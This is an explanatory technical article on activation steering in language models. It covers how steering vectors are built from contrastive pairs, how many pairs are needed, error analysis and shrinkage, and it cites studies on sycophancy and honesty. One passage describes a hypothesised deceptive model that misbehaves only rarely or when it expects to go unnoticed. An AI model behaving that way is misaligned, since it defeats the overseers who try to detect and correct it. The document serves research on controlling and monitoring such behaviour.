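# How many examples it takes to learn an intervention that controls a model's behaviour

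## Steering a model from a few labelled examples

Activation steering methods control a language model by changing the numbers it computes on the way to its output. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers and then predicts the next token. Each layer produces a vector of d numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta used in much of the research, has 32 layers and d = 4,096 (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*).

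Many traits that people can name, such as refusing a request or answering truthfully, seem to correspond to directions in a model's activation space. Pushing the activation along such a direction strengthens the trait, and pushing it the other way weakens it. The direction has to be estimated from labelled examples, and there may be only a handful for the behaviours that most worry safety researchers. The estimate's error depends on how many examples there are, how noisy they are, and how complicated the change being learned is.

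An intervention is any change to a model's activations or weights that is learned from data and meant to alter the model's behaviour. Most of the statistics relevant to interventions comes from work on ordinary regression, done long before language models existed.

### The basic recipe

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method that later work often returns to. The method uses contrastive pairs, each made up of two texts that differ only in whether they show the target behaviour.

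One of their pairs concerns sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A user named Harjit, a Sikh who professes a deep commitment to selfless service and equality, asks which of two statements the model agrees with more. Option A holds that living by the Sikh scripture is essential for spiritual fulfilment. Option B holds that Sikh teachings are a noble path but not the only one. The positive text is the whole question followed by the letter A, and the negative text is the same question followed by B. From there the procedure is short:

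1. Run the model on both texts and record the activation at the answer letter, at one chosen layer (layer 13 works well in the 7B model).
2. Subtract the negative activation from the positive one.
3. Average these differences over all n pairs. The result is the mean difference, which serves as the steering vector.
4. While the model writes a reply, add the vector, multiplied by a strength, to the activation at every position after the user's prompt.

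The steering vector is v̂ = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻), and steering replaces an activation h with h + αv̂, where α is the strength. The subtraction cancels whatever the two texts in a pair share, such as the topic of the question. Each difference still contains the contribution of the behaviour and some variation specific to that pair. Averaging over the n pairs reduces this variation.

Panickssery and colleagues used 1,000 pairs for sycophancy and between 290 and 1,000 for each of the other six behaviours. In a later version of the method, *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) uses 100 pairs of full written answers, one endorsing a user's mistake and one correcting it, and averages the activation over all the tokens of each answer. In another, *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) ends both texts of a pair with the same answer token, so that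 the difference between their activations doesn't reflect the answer letter.

### From one vector to a full map

A steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount. If some prompts need a larger shift than others, or one in a different direction, the shift has to depend on the activation. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an intervention as a function from an activation to an edited activation. The simplest such function after a constant shift is an affine map, which replaces an activation h with h + Ah + b, where A is a d × d matrix and b is a vector.

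The rank of A is the number of independent directions through which it acts. A rank-1 matrix reads one number off the activation and pushes along one direction in proportion to it. A rank-r matrix does this r times over, so it can be stored as a d × r matrix and an r × d matrix, about 2dr numbers in all. (The exact count is r(2d − r), because different pairs of factors give the same product.)

Two popular fine-tuning methods, LoRA and ReFT, keep the number of trainable parameters small by learning low-rank changes. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the first, which freezes the model's weight matrices and adds to each chosen one a trainable product of two thin matrices. With rank r, this takes r × (inputs + outputs) trainable parameters per weight matrix (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). ReFT freezes all the weights and trains a low-rank change to the activations. Its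 main form replaces an activation h with h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh), where Rh gives r coordinates of the activation, Wh + b gives their new values, and Rᵀ maps the difference back to the activation space. In the comparisons in *ReFT* (2024), making the new values constant halves the number of trainable parameters.

| Intervention | Free numbers | At d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | d | 4,096 |
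| Affine map of rank 1 | about 2d + d | 12,288 |
| Affine map of rank 8 | about 16d + d | 69,632 |
| Full affine map | d² + d | 16,781,312 |
| LoRA of rank 8, one d × d weight matrix | 16d | 65,536 |
| ReFT of rank 8, one layer | 16d + 8 | 65,544 |

A steering vector also has a strength, which adds one number. LoRA usually modifies many matrices, so its total is larger than the count for a single matrix. At rank 8, applying it to two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers takes 4,194,304 numbers.

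These counts are a rough first guide to how much data an intervention needs, but for a full affine map they give an exact minimum. Determining an affine map on a d-dimensional space takes at least d + 1 input-output examples, so when d = 4,096, fewer than 4,097 examples cannot determine the map even if the data contain no noise. Reduced-rank regression, which limits the map's rank, is the classical tool for fitting a much simpler one.

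### Two sources of error

A learned intervention can miss its target for two reasons. The approximation error, or bias, is what would remain with unlimited data, either because the chosen kind of intervention is too simple or because the examples misrepresent the target. The estimation error, or variance, comes from having fitted the intervention to one finite sample: another sample of the same size would have given another answer. For an estimate θ̂ of a quantity θ,

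E(θ̂ − θ)² = (E θ̂ − θ)² + Var(θ̂),

so the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. This is an identity, and *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) gives it in this form. It carries over to vectors if one adds up the d coordinates.

*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) makes the same split for whole classes of functions. Approximation error is the gap between the best member of the class and the best possible predictor, and estimation error is the gap between the fitted member and the best one. A model underfits if the class is too small and overfits if it is too large. These terms are closely related to bias and variance but not exactly the same (*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, 2019). *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) shows that the squared error of a regression splits exactly into two terms when the class is a linear space, or is convex with its best member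 in the interior. Matrices of rank at most r satisfy neither condition, since the sum of two rank-1 matrices generally has rank 2. For low-rank maps, the two-term sum is therefore a guide to reasoning and cannot be assumed to hold exactly.

A one-dimensional example shows why the better choice changes with n. Suppose the activation is a single number that equals −1 on half of all prompts and +1 on the other half. The shift that produces the wanted behaviour is 0.5 on the first kind of prompt and 1.5 on the second. Each labelled example gives the correct shift for its prompt plus noise with variance 4, and half of the n examples come from each kind of prompt.

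One option is to apply the same shift to every prompt, as a steering vector does. The best single shift is 1, which is off by 0.5 on every prompt, so its squared bias is 0.25. It is estimated by averaging all n examples, so its variance is 4/n. A separate shift for each kind of prompt, which in one dimension is a full affine map, has no bias, but each shift is estimated from only n/2 examples, so the variance is 8/n.

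| n | One shift: 0.25 + 4/n | Two shifts: 8/n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The cruder intervention has the lower error with fewer than 16 examples and the higher error with more, even though it is certain to be wrong on every prompt. Its error never falls below 0.25, however many examples are used. The crossing point depends on the noise variance, and would be four examples if the variance were 1 instead of 4.

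Adding more examples doesn't remove the bias from misleading ones, just as it doesn't lower that floor of 0.25. Panickssery and colleagues observed that activations in their format always separate according to whether the answer letter is A or B. If the sycophantic answer were always A, the mean difference would contain the directions for both the letter and sycophancy, and using a million pairs would only make the estimate of that mixture more precise.

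### Why the examples run short

The number of labelled examples is not much of a constraint for sycophancy. Braun used 36 datasets of 1,000 questions each, covering traits from short-sightedness to a willingness to manipulate people. Somebody had already described these behaviours and turned them into multiple-choice questions. Examples are harder to get when they have to be real instances of a model misbehaving.

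Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, plan for a future in which developers have many records of good behaviour but perhaps only one to three verified cases of misalignment. They say this could happen because training has removed most unsafe behaviour, or because the model is deceptive and misbehaves only rarely or only when it expects to go unnoticed. They want to prepare for the deceptive model. They tested detection of spam and dishonesty, so their experiments illustrate the shortage but don't show that it occurs for dangerous behaviour.

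Each label also takes a lot of work to verify. A false answer is a lie only if it contradicts what the model believes. In the honesty benchmark that Tyagi and Heimersheim use, the model therefore first answers several neutral questions, which establish what it believes, and is then pressured to answer otherwise. They keep only the cases where the model's initial belief was correct. One label thus requires several runs of the model and a comparison between them, and labelling subtler misconduct may require an expert to read the whole record. Choosing the steering strength takes work too. Bao and colleagues note that the usual search requires sampling hundreds of steered responses for each vector.

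Examples also take time to collect. When users discover a new way to make a deployed model misbehave, the developer starts with only the cases they have reported. Waiting for a few hundred more leaves the failure unfixed in the meantime. Writing artificial pairs is faster, but they may differ from the real failure in ways that nobody notices, so this trades estimation error for approximation error.

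### What counts as error

There are three different things one might measure about a learned intervention, and studies do not always measure the same one.

Most of the theory concerns how far the estimated vector or map lies from the one that unlimited examples would give. The usual measures are squared distance and, when only direction matters, cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Estimating this distance takes little compute, since it doesn't require generating text.

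A developer wants steering to change a model's behaviour. Braun measures this change through logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. He subtracts the logit of the answer that does not show the behaviour from the logit of the answer that does, and records how much steering changes the difference. Other studies ask a second model to grade free-form replies. The result can depend on the measure. When Panickssery and colleagues added their sycophancy vector to Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-4's rating of sycophancy in open-ended answers rose from 0.58 to 1.26 on a ten-point scale, but the probability of the sycophantic option in multiple-choice questions fell from 0.69 to 0.62.

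A side effect is any change in behaviour other than the intended one. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures side effects by subtracting the steered model's score from the unsteered model's score on the same prompts, so a positive number means damage. It tests fluency, relevance to the instruction, general knowledge, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks, social bias and truthfulness. Across 23 methods on two Gemma models, stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. A higher strength can therefore by itself make one vector look better than another, so a fair comparison has to include both effects.

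Distance is only a stand-in for these other two measures. For a small push, the change in any behaviour score is roughly α g·v, where g lists the score's sensitivity to each of the d coordinates. Using the estimate v̂ instead of the ideal v* therefore changes the score by roughly α g·(v̂ − v*), which is at most α‖g‖‖v̂ − v*‖. A small distance guarantees nearly the same behaviour as the ideal vector would produce, but a large distance may also have little effect, because the discrepancy may lie in directions to which the score is insensitive. If the discrepancy pointed in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, on average only 1/4,096 of its squared length would lie along g. Real sampling errors are not spread evenly across directions, so the true share could be much larger.

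Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove the extreme case within the same linear approximation. If some directions have no effect on the later layers, adding one of them to a steering vector leaves the output unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. They also tested vectors built from 50 pairs for each of five traits, on two models. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length one changed the trait scores by about 0.12 standard deviations, which is small enough to count as negligible by the usual threshold. Replacing the mean difference with a vector from principal component analysis changed the scores by less than 0.27 standard deviations, although the cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two vectors that both barely steer the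 model would pass the same test, and it is hard to see how else vectors pointing partly in opposite directions could agree.

Braun's evidence is firmer on this point because he compares steering with each vector to no steering. He trained vectors for the same behaviours using seven prompt styles. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors from every style moved the average logit gap in the intended direction, and no style was clearly better than the others.

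Being very close to the unlimited-data limit doesn't guarantee that a vector steers well either, because the limit itself may be a poor intervention. And an estimation error that doesn't affect the target behaviour may still damage fluency or arithmetic, which are sensitive to different errors.

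## How many pairs one steering direction needs

A mean difference is an average, so its sampling error follows the ordinary rules for averages. The difference for pair i is δᵢ = μ + εᵢ, where μ is the true mean that unlimited pairs from the same source would give, and εᵢ is noise from whatever is peculiar to that pair, such as its topic or wording. The noise has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, whose diagonal contains the variances of the d coordinates. We assume for now that the pairs are independent.

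### Error and cosine

The mean difference v̂ equals μ plus the average of n noise vectors. The squared length of that average is the sum of all n² inner products εᵢ·εⱼ, divided by n². The products of two different pairs have expectation zero, because the pairs are independent. The other n products each have expectation tr(Σ), the sum of the variances over all coordinates. Therefore

E‖v̂ − μ‖² = tr(Σ)/n.

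This result is exact and doesn't require normally distributed noise. Using four times as many pairs halves the typical distance from μ.

How much a given distance matters depends on the length of μ. The noise-to-signal ratio R = tr(Σ)/‖μ‖² takes this into account, and the relative squared error is R/n. The noise also lengthens the vector, since the expected squared length of v̂ is ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/n. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) gives the same expression for averaged training gradients and calls the ratio the noise scale. The expected inner product of v̂ with μ is simply ‖μ‖², so dividing by the two lengths gives

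cos(v̂, μ) ≈ 1/√(1 + R/n).

This formula is approximate because it replaces random values with their expected values. It works well if the noise spreads over many directions. If most of the noise lay along a single direction, the cosine would vary a lot from sample to sample.

Solving for n gives the number of pairs that a target cosine c requires:

n = R·c²/(1 − c²).

Suppose R = 20, so the squared length of the noise in a single difference is on average 20 times that of the signal. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 then takes 20 × 0.81/0.19, or about 85 pairs. Reaching 0.95 takes about 185, and 0.99 takes about 985.

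A steering vector of length one whose cosine with μ is 0.9 pushes the activation 90% as far along μ as a perfectly aligned vector of that length would. It also pushes the activation by 0.44 in a perpendicular direction. This perpendicular push falls to 0.31 at cosine 0.95 and 0.14 at 0.99. Once the cosine reaches 0.9, extra pairs add little to the push along μ and mainly reduce the perpendicular push, which may have side effects.

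None of these formulas contains the dimension d. If the noise occupied only 50 of 4,096 directions, the other 4,046 would add nothing to tr(Σ). Estimating 4,096 numbers can take as few as 85 pairs because only the total error matters, relative to the length of the whole vector. A wider model needs more pairs if every added coordinate adds noise and μ stays the same length, but if the trait also spreads over the added coordinates, R may not change.

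### Estimating R from a pilot sample

A developer can estimate R from a few dozen pairs before collecting the rest. The inner product of two different differences, δᵢ·δⱼ, has expectation ‖μ‖², because their noise is independent. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) proves that the average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the squared length of the mean, again for gradients, and the same proof works for activations. The expected squared length of a single difference is ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ). If all the differences have similar lengths, the average cosine ρ between them is therefore about 1/(1 + R), which gives

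R ≈ (1 − ρ)/ρ.

| Average cosine ρ | R | Pairs for cosine 0.9 | For 0.95 | For 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 2 | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| 0.17 | 5 | 21 | 46 | 246 |
| 0.048 | 20 | 85 | 185 | 985 |
| 0.0099 | 100 | 426 | 926 | 4,925 |

Differences that look almost perpendicular to each other can thus still have a usable mean. Telling a small ρ from zero is harder. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.016 to 0.020 for the models it studies. A single cosine of 0.05 stands out against that if the noise spreads evenly over all d directions. If the noise spread evenly over only 100 directions, the standard deviation would be 0.1, and a single cosine of 0.05 would not stand out.

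Averaging over many cosines makes the estimate of ρ more precise. With R = 20, noise spread evenly over 100 directions and a pilot sample of 30 pairs, the standard error of ρ is about 0.009. Two standard errors either side of ρ = 0.048 correspond to values of R from about 14 to 33. The developer would then need between about 60 and 140 pairs for a cosine of 0.9, a range narrow enough for planning.

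It is tempting to skip the pairwise products and use the squared length of the mean difference as an estimate of ‖μ‖². This makes R look too small, because noise lengthens the mean difference. With R = 20 and n = 20, the expected squared length is double the true one, and R comes out at about 10. Comparing averages of two different sizes fixes this, as *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* does with small and large batches. If A is the average squared length of the single differences and M is the squared length of their mean, the corrected estimate is

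R̂ = n(A − M)/(nM − A).

The numerator and denominator are each unbiased up to a common factor, but their ratio is still somewhat biased. If the denominator is close to zero or negative, the pilot sample is too small to show any common direction.

The cosine shortcut also ignores length, although longer differences count for more in the mean. If the lengths vary independently of direction, with a standard deviation of half their average, a ρ of 0.048 corresponds to an R of about 25 instead of 20. R̂ avoids this problem by using inner products. Braun plotted the lengths for 36 datasets and found roughly bell-shaped distributions, so extreme lengths shouldn't dominate in those datasets.

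Anything that every pair shares counts as signal, even if it isn't part of the behaviour. A shared answer letter, for example, would raise ρ and make the estimate of R misleadingly low. If some pairs share part of their noise, ρ is also too high, and the estimate can be badly wrong.

### Pairs that share a template or a question

Developers often multiply a small stock of material by combining it. They write P prompt templates, meaning fixed wordings such as an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and apply each one to the same Q questions. This gives PQ differences, but two differences with the same template also share that template's peculiarities. Split the noise into a part for the template, a part for the question and a remainder, all uncorrelated. The expected squared error of the mean difference becomes

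tr(Σ_T)/P + tr(Σ_Q)/Q + tr(Σ_E)/(PQ),

where the three matrices are the covariances of the template part, the question part and the remainder.

Suppose templates account for 20% of the total variance, questions for 20% and the remainder for 60%. With 5 templates and 100 questions, the error as a share of tr(Σ) is

0.2/5 + 0.2/100 + 0.6/500 = 0.0432.

The average of n independent pairs has error tr(Σ)/n, so the average of these 500 differences is about as accurate as the average of 1/0.0432, or about 23, independent ones. With R = 20, this gives a cosine of about 0.73, whereas the simple formula with n = 500 gives 0.98.

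Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the five templates. Unlimited questions would raise the effective number only from 23 to 25. Using 20 templates and 25 questions to get the same number of differences would raise it to about 52, and 500 pairs that each had their own template and question would give the full 500. With these variance shares, adding a sixth template raises the effective number more than adding hundreds of questions.

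Ignoring the shared templates also makes the estimate of R too low. In the example with 5 templates and 100 questions, averaging all the pairwise cosines gives a ρ of about 0.087, and so an R of 10.5 instead of 20. A developer who trusted both this R and n = 500 would expect a cosine of 0.99.

The remedy is to group the inner products by what the two differences share. If they share neither template nor question, the inner products average to ‖μ‖². If they share only the template, the average is ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ_T), and if they share only the question, it is ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ_Q). Subtracting the first average from the other two gives the template and question shares of the variance. With five templates, the template share will be a crude estimate because there are only ten pairs of templates to compare.

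*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) used a crossed design of this kind. For each of 50 behaviours, it combined five positive and five negative prompts with 20 questions, giving 200 examples, or 100 differences if each positive prompt has a negative partner. With the example's variance shares, those 100 differences would provide as much information as about 18 independent ones, but the real shares could be quite different.

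Some evidence suggests that the template part can be large. The vectors from Braun's prompt styles have cosines of 0.07 to 0.86 with each other. Converting these in the same way as ρ gives a template variance of 0.16 to 13 times ‖μ‖², depending on the two styles. But his styles differ much more than two wordings of one instruction would. Some include five worked examples, and some take the activation before the model has answered. Much of this variance may also lie in directions that do not affect the behaviour, because the vectors steered about equally well.

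The template part is an error only if the developer will use the vector on prompts outside the template. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) builds each direction from about 50 pairs in one shared template. If the developer uses the vector only with that template, the template's effect on the direction is part of the target, and the 50 pairs can count in full. With other prompts, P is 1, and at a template share of 20% the pairs would be worth at most five independent pairs, however many questions they covered. Resampling the questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because every resample would contain the same template.

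### Measured convergence

Braun measured how quickly the mean difference stabilises as pairs are added, using layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets. For each dataset, he used the mean difference of 500 pairs as the reference. He then drew 25 random subsets at each size (15, 30 and so on up to 150 pairs) and calculated the cosine between each subset's mean difference and the reference. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. He concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets and used 250 in his other experiments.

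These cosines are somewhat too high as measures of the distance from μ, because Braun drew the subsets from the same 500 pairs that make up the reference. The two vectors therefore have some of their noise in common. For a subset of n pairs from a pool of N, the expected cosine is about

√((1 + R/N)/(1 + R/n)),

which exceeds the cosine with μ by a factor of √(1 + R/N). With R = 20, a subset of 150 has a cosine of about 0.96 with the reference but only 0.94 with μ. The gap grows as the signal weakens. If the pairs had no common direction at all, a subset of 150 would still have a cosine of about √(150/500) = 0.55 with the reference.

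Solving the formula for R also gives an estimate from Braun's results. A cosine of 0.95 with 150 pairs corresponds to an R of about 24, whereas ignoring the overlap would give 16. If the pairs are independent and his single prompt format is the target, most of his datasets therefore have an R below about 24. At R = 24, the cosine with μ is about 0.93 with 150 pairs and 0.95 with his default of 250. R = 20 is a reasonable cautious guess for multiple-choice data of this kind, though some of the 36 datasets converged more slowly.

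When Braun repeated the experiment with subsets of 10 to 100 pairs, the behaviours that the full vector steers better generally converged faster. This makes sense if some behaviours have a consistent direction, since a high ρ means both a low R and a vector that suits most prompts. More data may therefore do little to improve a weak vector, because the behaviours that need the most pairs also tend to be those for which even a precisely estimated mean difference works poorly.

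*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions faster convergence in passing. Vectors from 5 to 30 samples varied too much to show differences between prompt styles, while vectors from 200 to 500 samples had cosines above 0.99 with each other. At R = 20, two vectors from separate sets of 200 pairs should have a cosine of only 1/(1 + 20/200), or 0.91. A cosine of 0.99 would require an R of about 2 at 200 pairs, or samples that overlap heavily. Braun's thesis is the better guide because it describes its procedure in more detail.

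Languages have much stronger directions than most of these behaviours. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, subtracted the average activation on sentences in other languages from the average on sentences in a target language. They did this for 28 languages in six models, using the first 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000 sentences. In every model, the median cosine between the 100-sentence and 1,000-sentence vectors was at least 0.99. They nested the smaller sets in the larger ones to isolate the effect of adding sentences, so their cosines need the same correction as Braun's. By the corrected formula, R is about 2 for a typical language and layer.

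Some languages converged more slowly than average. For the worst language in each model, the cosine with 100 sentences, averaged over layers, ranged from about 0.96 in the Aya models to about 0.86 in Qwen2.5-7B. A cosine of 0.86 corresponds roughly to an R of 40. Qwen2.5-72B, which is much larger and has wider activations, was no less stable than the smaller models, as expected if stability depends on R rather than d.

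These experiments all measure direction, but Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) measured behaviour in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*. They built vectors for Llama 3 8B and 70B from 1, 2, 3, 5 and more examples and counted how often steering changed the answers to held-out multiple-choice questions. Adding examples beyond about 80 brought little improvement, and the curves for different sample sizes nearly coincided beyond 100. Vectors from 160 examples performed almost the same as vectors from five times as many. At R = 20, the formula gives a cosine of 0.89 with 80 pairs and 0.94 with 160, so it roughly predicts a plateau in this range.

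The damage to other abilities declined sooner. Hao and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a steering strength of 2. Vectors made from one example lowered the 8B model's score by 30.7% and the 70B model's by 60.0%. With three examples, the losses were 4.8% and 17.3%. With five or more, the 8B model scored slightly above its unsteered level, while the 70B model's loss varied between 7.4% and 13.8% with no clear trend.

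Some of the damage from the smallest samples probably comes from the vector's length rather than its direction. Hao and colleagues' formula adds the mean difference without rescaling it. At R = 20, a one-pair vector is typically √21, or 4.6, times as long as μ, and a five-pair vector 2.2 times as long. The same nominal strength therefore changes the model's activations much more. This would also fit Bas and Novak's finding that vectors from small datasets do best at lower strengths. A comparison of sample sizes should therefore use vectors of equal length or a separately chosen strength for each.

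### The numbers of pairs in published work

Published studies have used between one and a thousand pairs. Activation addition, an early method, took the difference between a single pair of prompts, according to *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). That paper uses 300 examples per behaviour for multiple-choice questions and 128 pairs for open-ended text. Yang and colleagues compared training sets of 6, 12, 36, 72 and 144 labelled rows per concept, the largest of which can make at most 72 pairs.

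The table gives the cosine that the formula predicts for these numbers, assuming independent pairs.

| Study | Pairs | R = 5 | R = 20 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | 1 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* | about 50 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Yang and colleagues, full data | at most 72 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Hundia and colleagues, open-ended | 128 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
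| Braun | 250 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Hundia and colleagues, multiple-choice | 300 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Panickssery and colleagues, largest datasets | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

A vector made from one pair is poor but far from random. A cosine of 0.22 in 4,096 dimensions is about 14 times the standard deviation for random directions, and the expected push along μ is the same as with a thousand pairs. The problem is the vector's components in other directions. Panickssery and colleagues say that activation addition doesn't work consistently across behaviours, and that they use hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Hao and colleagues made vectors from one pair of short descriptions of a behaviour, and these transferred badly to multiple-choice questions. But the descriptions also had a different format from the questions, so the number of pairs may not have been the main cause. Vectors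 optimised by gradient descent on one example are a separate case, since they are not averages.

For multiple-choice behaviours with an R of 20 or less, most of the studies in the table have enough pairs for a cosine of about 0.9, and in those with 250 or more pairs, sampling error is no longer the main concern. The number needed for open-ended text is less certain because the two answers in a pair can also differ in length, structure and content. These differences add variance, although averaging over many tokens removes some of it. R can also change with how broadly the developer defines the concept. A pilot estimate on the actual data is therefore safer than using the number of pairs from another study.

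## Shrinking noisy estimates of means and covariances

A developer who has 20 pairs and needs 85 can collect more or try to get a better estimate from the 20. Shrinkage tries to improve the estimate by pulling it toward a simpler target, which adds some bias but removes more variance. How much this helps a steering vector depends on the target.

### Shrinking toward zero

Suppose that x is a noisy measurement of a vector θ, with independent normal errors of variance s² in each of d coordinates. The obvious estimate of θ is x itself. In 1961, James and Stein showed that a shortened version of x does better:

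θ̂ = (1 − (d − 2)s²/‖x‖²) x.

If d is at least 3, this estimate has a lower expected squared error than x, whatever θ is. The proof rests on an identity due to Stein, which Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning-Free Covariance-Aware Sequential Shrinkage for Multi-Source Estimation*, state in a general form. For a smooth correction g(x),

E‖x + g(x) − θ‖² = ds² + E[2s² div g(x) + ‖g(x)‖²],

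where div g is the sum of the derivatives ∂gⱼ/∂xⱼ. The unknown θ has dropped out of the right-hand side. Taking g(x) = −cx/‖x‖² gives div g = −c(d − 2)/‖x‖², so the expected error is

ds² − (2c(d − 2)s² − c²) E[1/‖x‖²].

The saving is largest at c = (d − 2)s², which is the James–Stein formula, and it is positive for every θ.

Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the assumption of equal variances doesn't hold. The identity still guarantees that some shrinkage toward zero helps, as long as the total variance is more than twice the largest variance in any single direction.

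For a steering vector, there is a simpler route to nearly the same answer, and it doesn't need normal noise. Multiply the mean difference v̂ by a constant c. The expected squared error is then

(1 − c)²‖μ‖² + c² tr(Σ)/n,

which is smallest at

c = 1/(1 + R/n).

James–Stein shrinkage in effect estimates this factor from the length of v̂. With R = 20, the factor and its effect are as follows.

| Pairs | Best factor | Relative squared error before | After | Cosine with μ, before and after |
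|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.98 |

The last column shows the problem with shrinking toward zero. Multiplying a vector by a positive number changes its length but not its direction, and steering already multiplies the vector by a strength, so using 0.2v̂ at strength 5 is the same as using v̂ at strength 1. A developer who searches over strengths gains nothing from this shrinkage, even though it reduces squared error. With five pairs, the error drops from 4.00 to 0.80, but a vector of zeros would have an error of only 1.00.

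The factor c is still a useful first guess at the strength. It is cautious because squared distance penalises a weak push along μ as much as an unwanted push in another direction. On average, the shrunken vector pushes only c times as far along μ as the original. Someone who cares more about the behaviour than about side effects would choose a higher strength.

The formula implies that vectors from fewer pairs should work best at lower strengths, which is what Bas and Novak found. They tried strengths from 1 to 10, and with larger datasets the trait kept getting stronger as they raised the strength. They also found that the raw difference between positive and negative activations got smaller as the sample grew. The expected squared length, ‖μ‖²(1 + R/n), also falls as n grows.

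Shrinkage theory is an inferred explanation for Bas and Novak's result. They did not estimate R or compare vectors of equal length, and they plot the pattern for only one persona, a vegan. Vector length alone might explain the pattern. If the model's answers break down once the added vector exceeds a certain length, the best strength is proportional to 1/√(1 + R/n). Going from 5 to 100 pairs at R = 20 would then roughly double the best strength, whereas minimising the squared distance would raise it about fourfold. Measuring the best strength at several sample sizes could distinguish these two rules.

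### Shrinking toward a related vector

Shrinkage can improve the direction if the target is something other than zero. Suppose the developer already has a vector s for a related behaviour, built from plenty of examples, and uses the blend (1 − t)v̂ + ts. If s is fixed in advance, the expected squared error is

(1 − t)² tr(Σ)/n + t²‖s − μ‖².

A small enough t always lowers the error, because the variance falls in proportion to t while the squared bias grows only with t². Using s alone gives a lower error than v̂ only if ‖s − μ‖² < tr(Σ)/n. Shrinking towards s is better than shrinking towards zero only if s is closer to μ, that is, if ‖s − μ‖ < ‖μ‖.

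For direction, the condition is weaker, because the developer can rescale s. Let k be the cosine between s and μ, and suppose that the sampling error in v̂ has nothing to do with s. By the same approximation that gave the cosine formula, the best weighted sum of v̂ and s has a cosine C with μ that satisfies

C²/(1 − C²) = n/R + k²/(1 − k²).

Without s, only the term n/R would remain, so the related vector is equivalent to R·k²/(1 − k²) extra pairs. At R = 20, that is about 7 pairs for a cosine of 0.5 and about 52 for a cosine of 0.85.

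Real cosines can fall at either end of this range. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, computed mean differences between factual and hallucinated answers in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Vectors from two sets of question categories within TruthfulQA had an average cosine of 0.85. Vectors from different datasets had an average cosine of 0.12 in absolute value. By the formula, a vector at 0.12 is worth about 0.3 of a pair. All of these vectors were supposed to represent hallucination, so a vector for one behaviour may be of little use in estimating the vector for another, even when both behaviours have the same name.

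The developer also has to choose the weight without knowing k. With 20 pairs, R = 20 and noise spread evenly over 100 directions, an estimate of k has a standard error of about 0.1. That is precise enough to detect a cosine of 0.5, but an estimate of a cosine of 0.12 could easily have the wrong sign.

Jing and colleagues derive a weight that needs no validation set. If the source vector is known almost exactly, their weight becomes

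t = min(1, (tr(Σ)/n)/‖s − v̂‖²),

the expected noise divided by the observed squared gap. If the gap is no bigger than noise alone would produce, the estimate moves all the way to s. If it is much bigger, the estimate hardly moves. For several sources, they apply the correction one source at a time, since averaging the sources first would let a few distant ones spoil the close ones. On real data, this lowered the mean squared error by 37.6% compared with using the target data alone. Their guarantees are for Gaussian means and related regression problems, and applying them to steering vectors is an extrapolation.

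### Shrinking some coordinates more than others

Unequal shrinkage also changes the direction, and it needs no second behaviour. The argument that gave 1/(1 + R/n) works for each coordinate separately. If coordinate j has true mean μⱼ and noise variance σⱼ², its best factor is

μⱼ²/(μⱼ² + σⱼ²/n).

Suppose half of the coordinates contain 90% of the squared length of μ, the other half contain 10%, and both halves have equal noise. With R = 20 and 20 pairs, the best shrinkage factors are 0.64 and 0.17, and applying them raises the estimate's cosine with μ from 0.71 to 0.77. Reaching 0.77 without shrinkage would take about nine more pairs.

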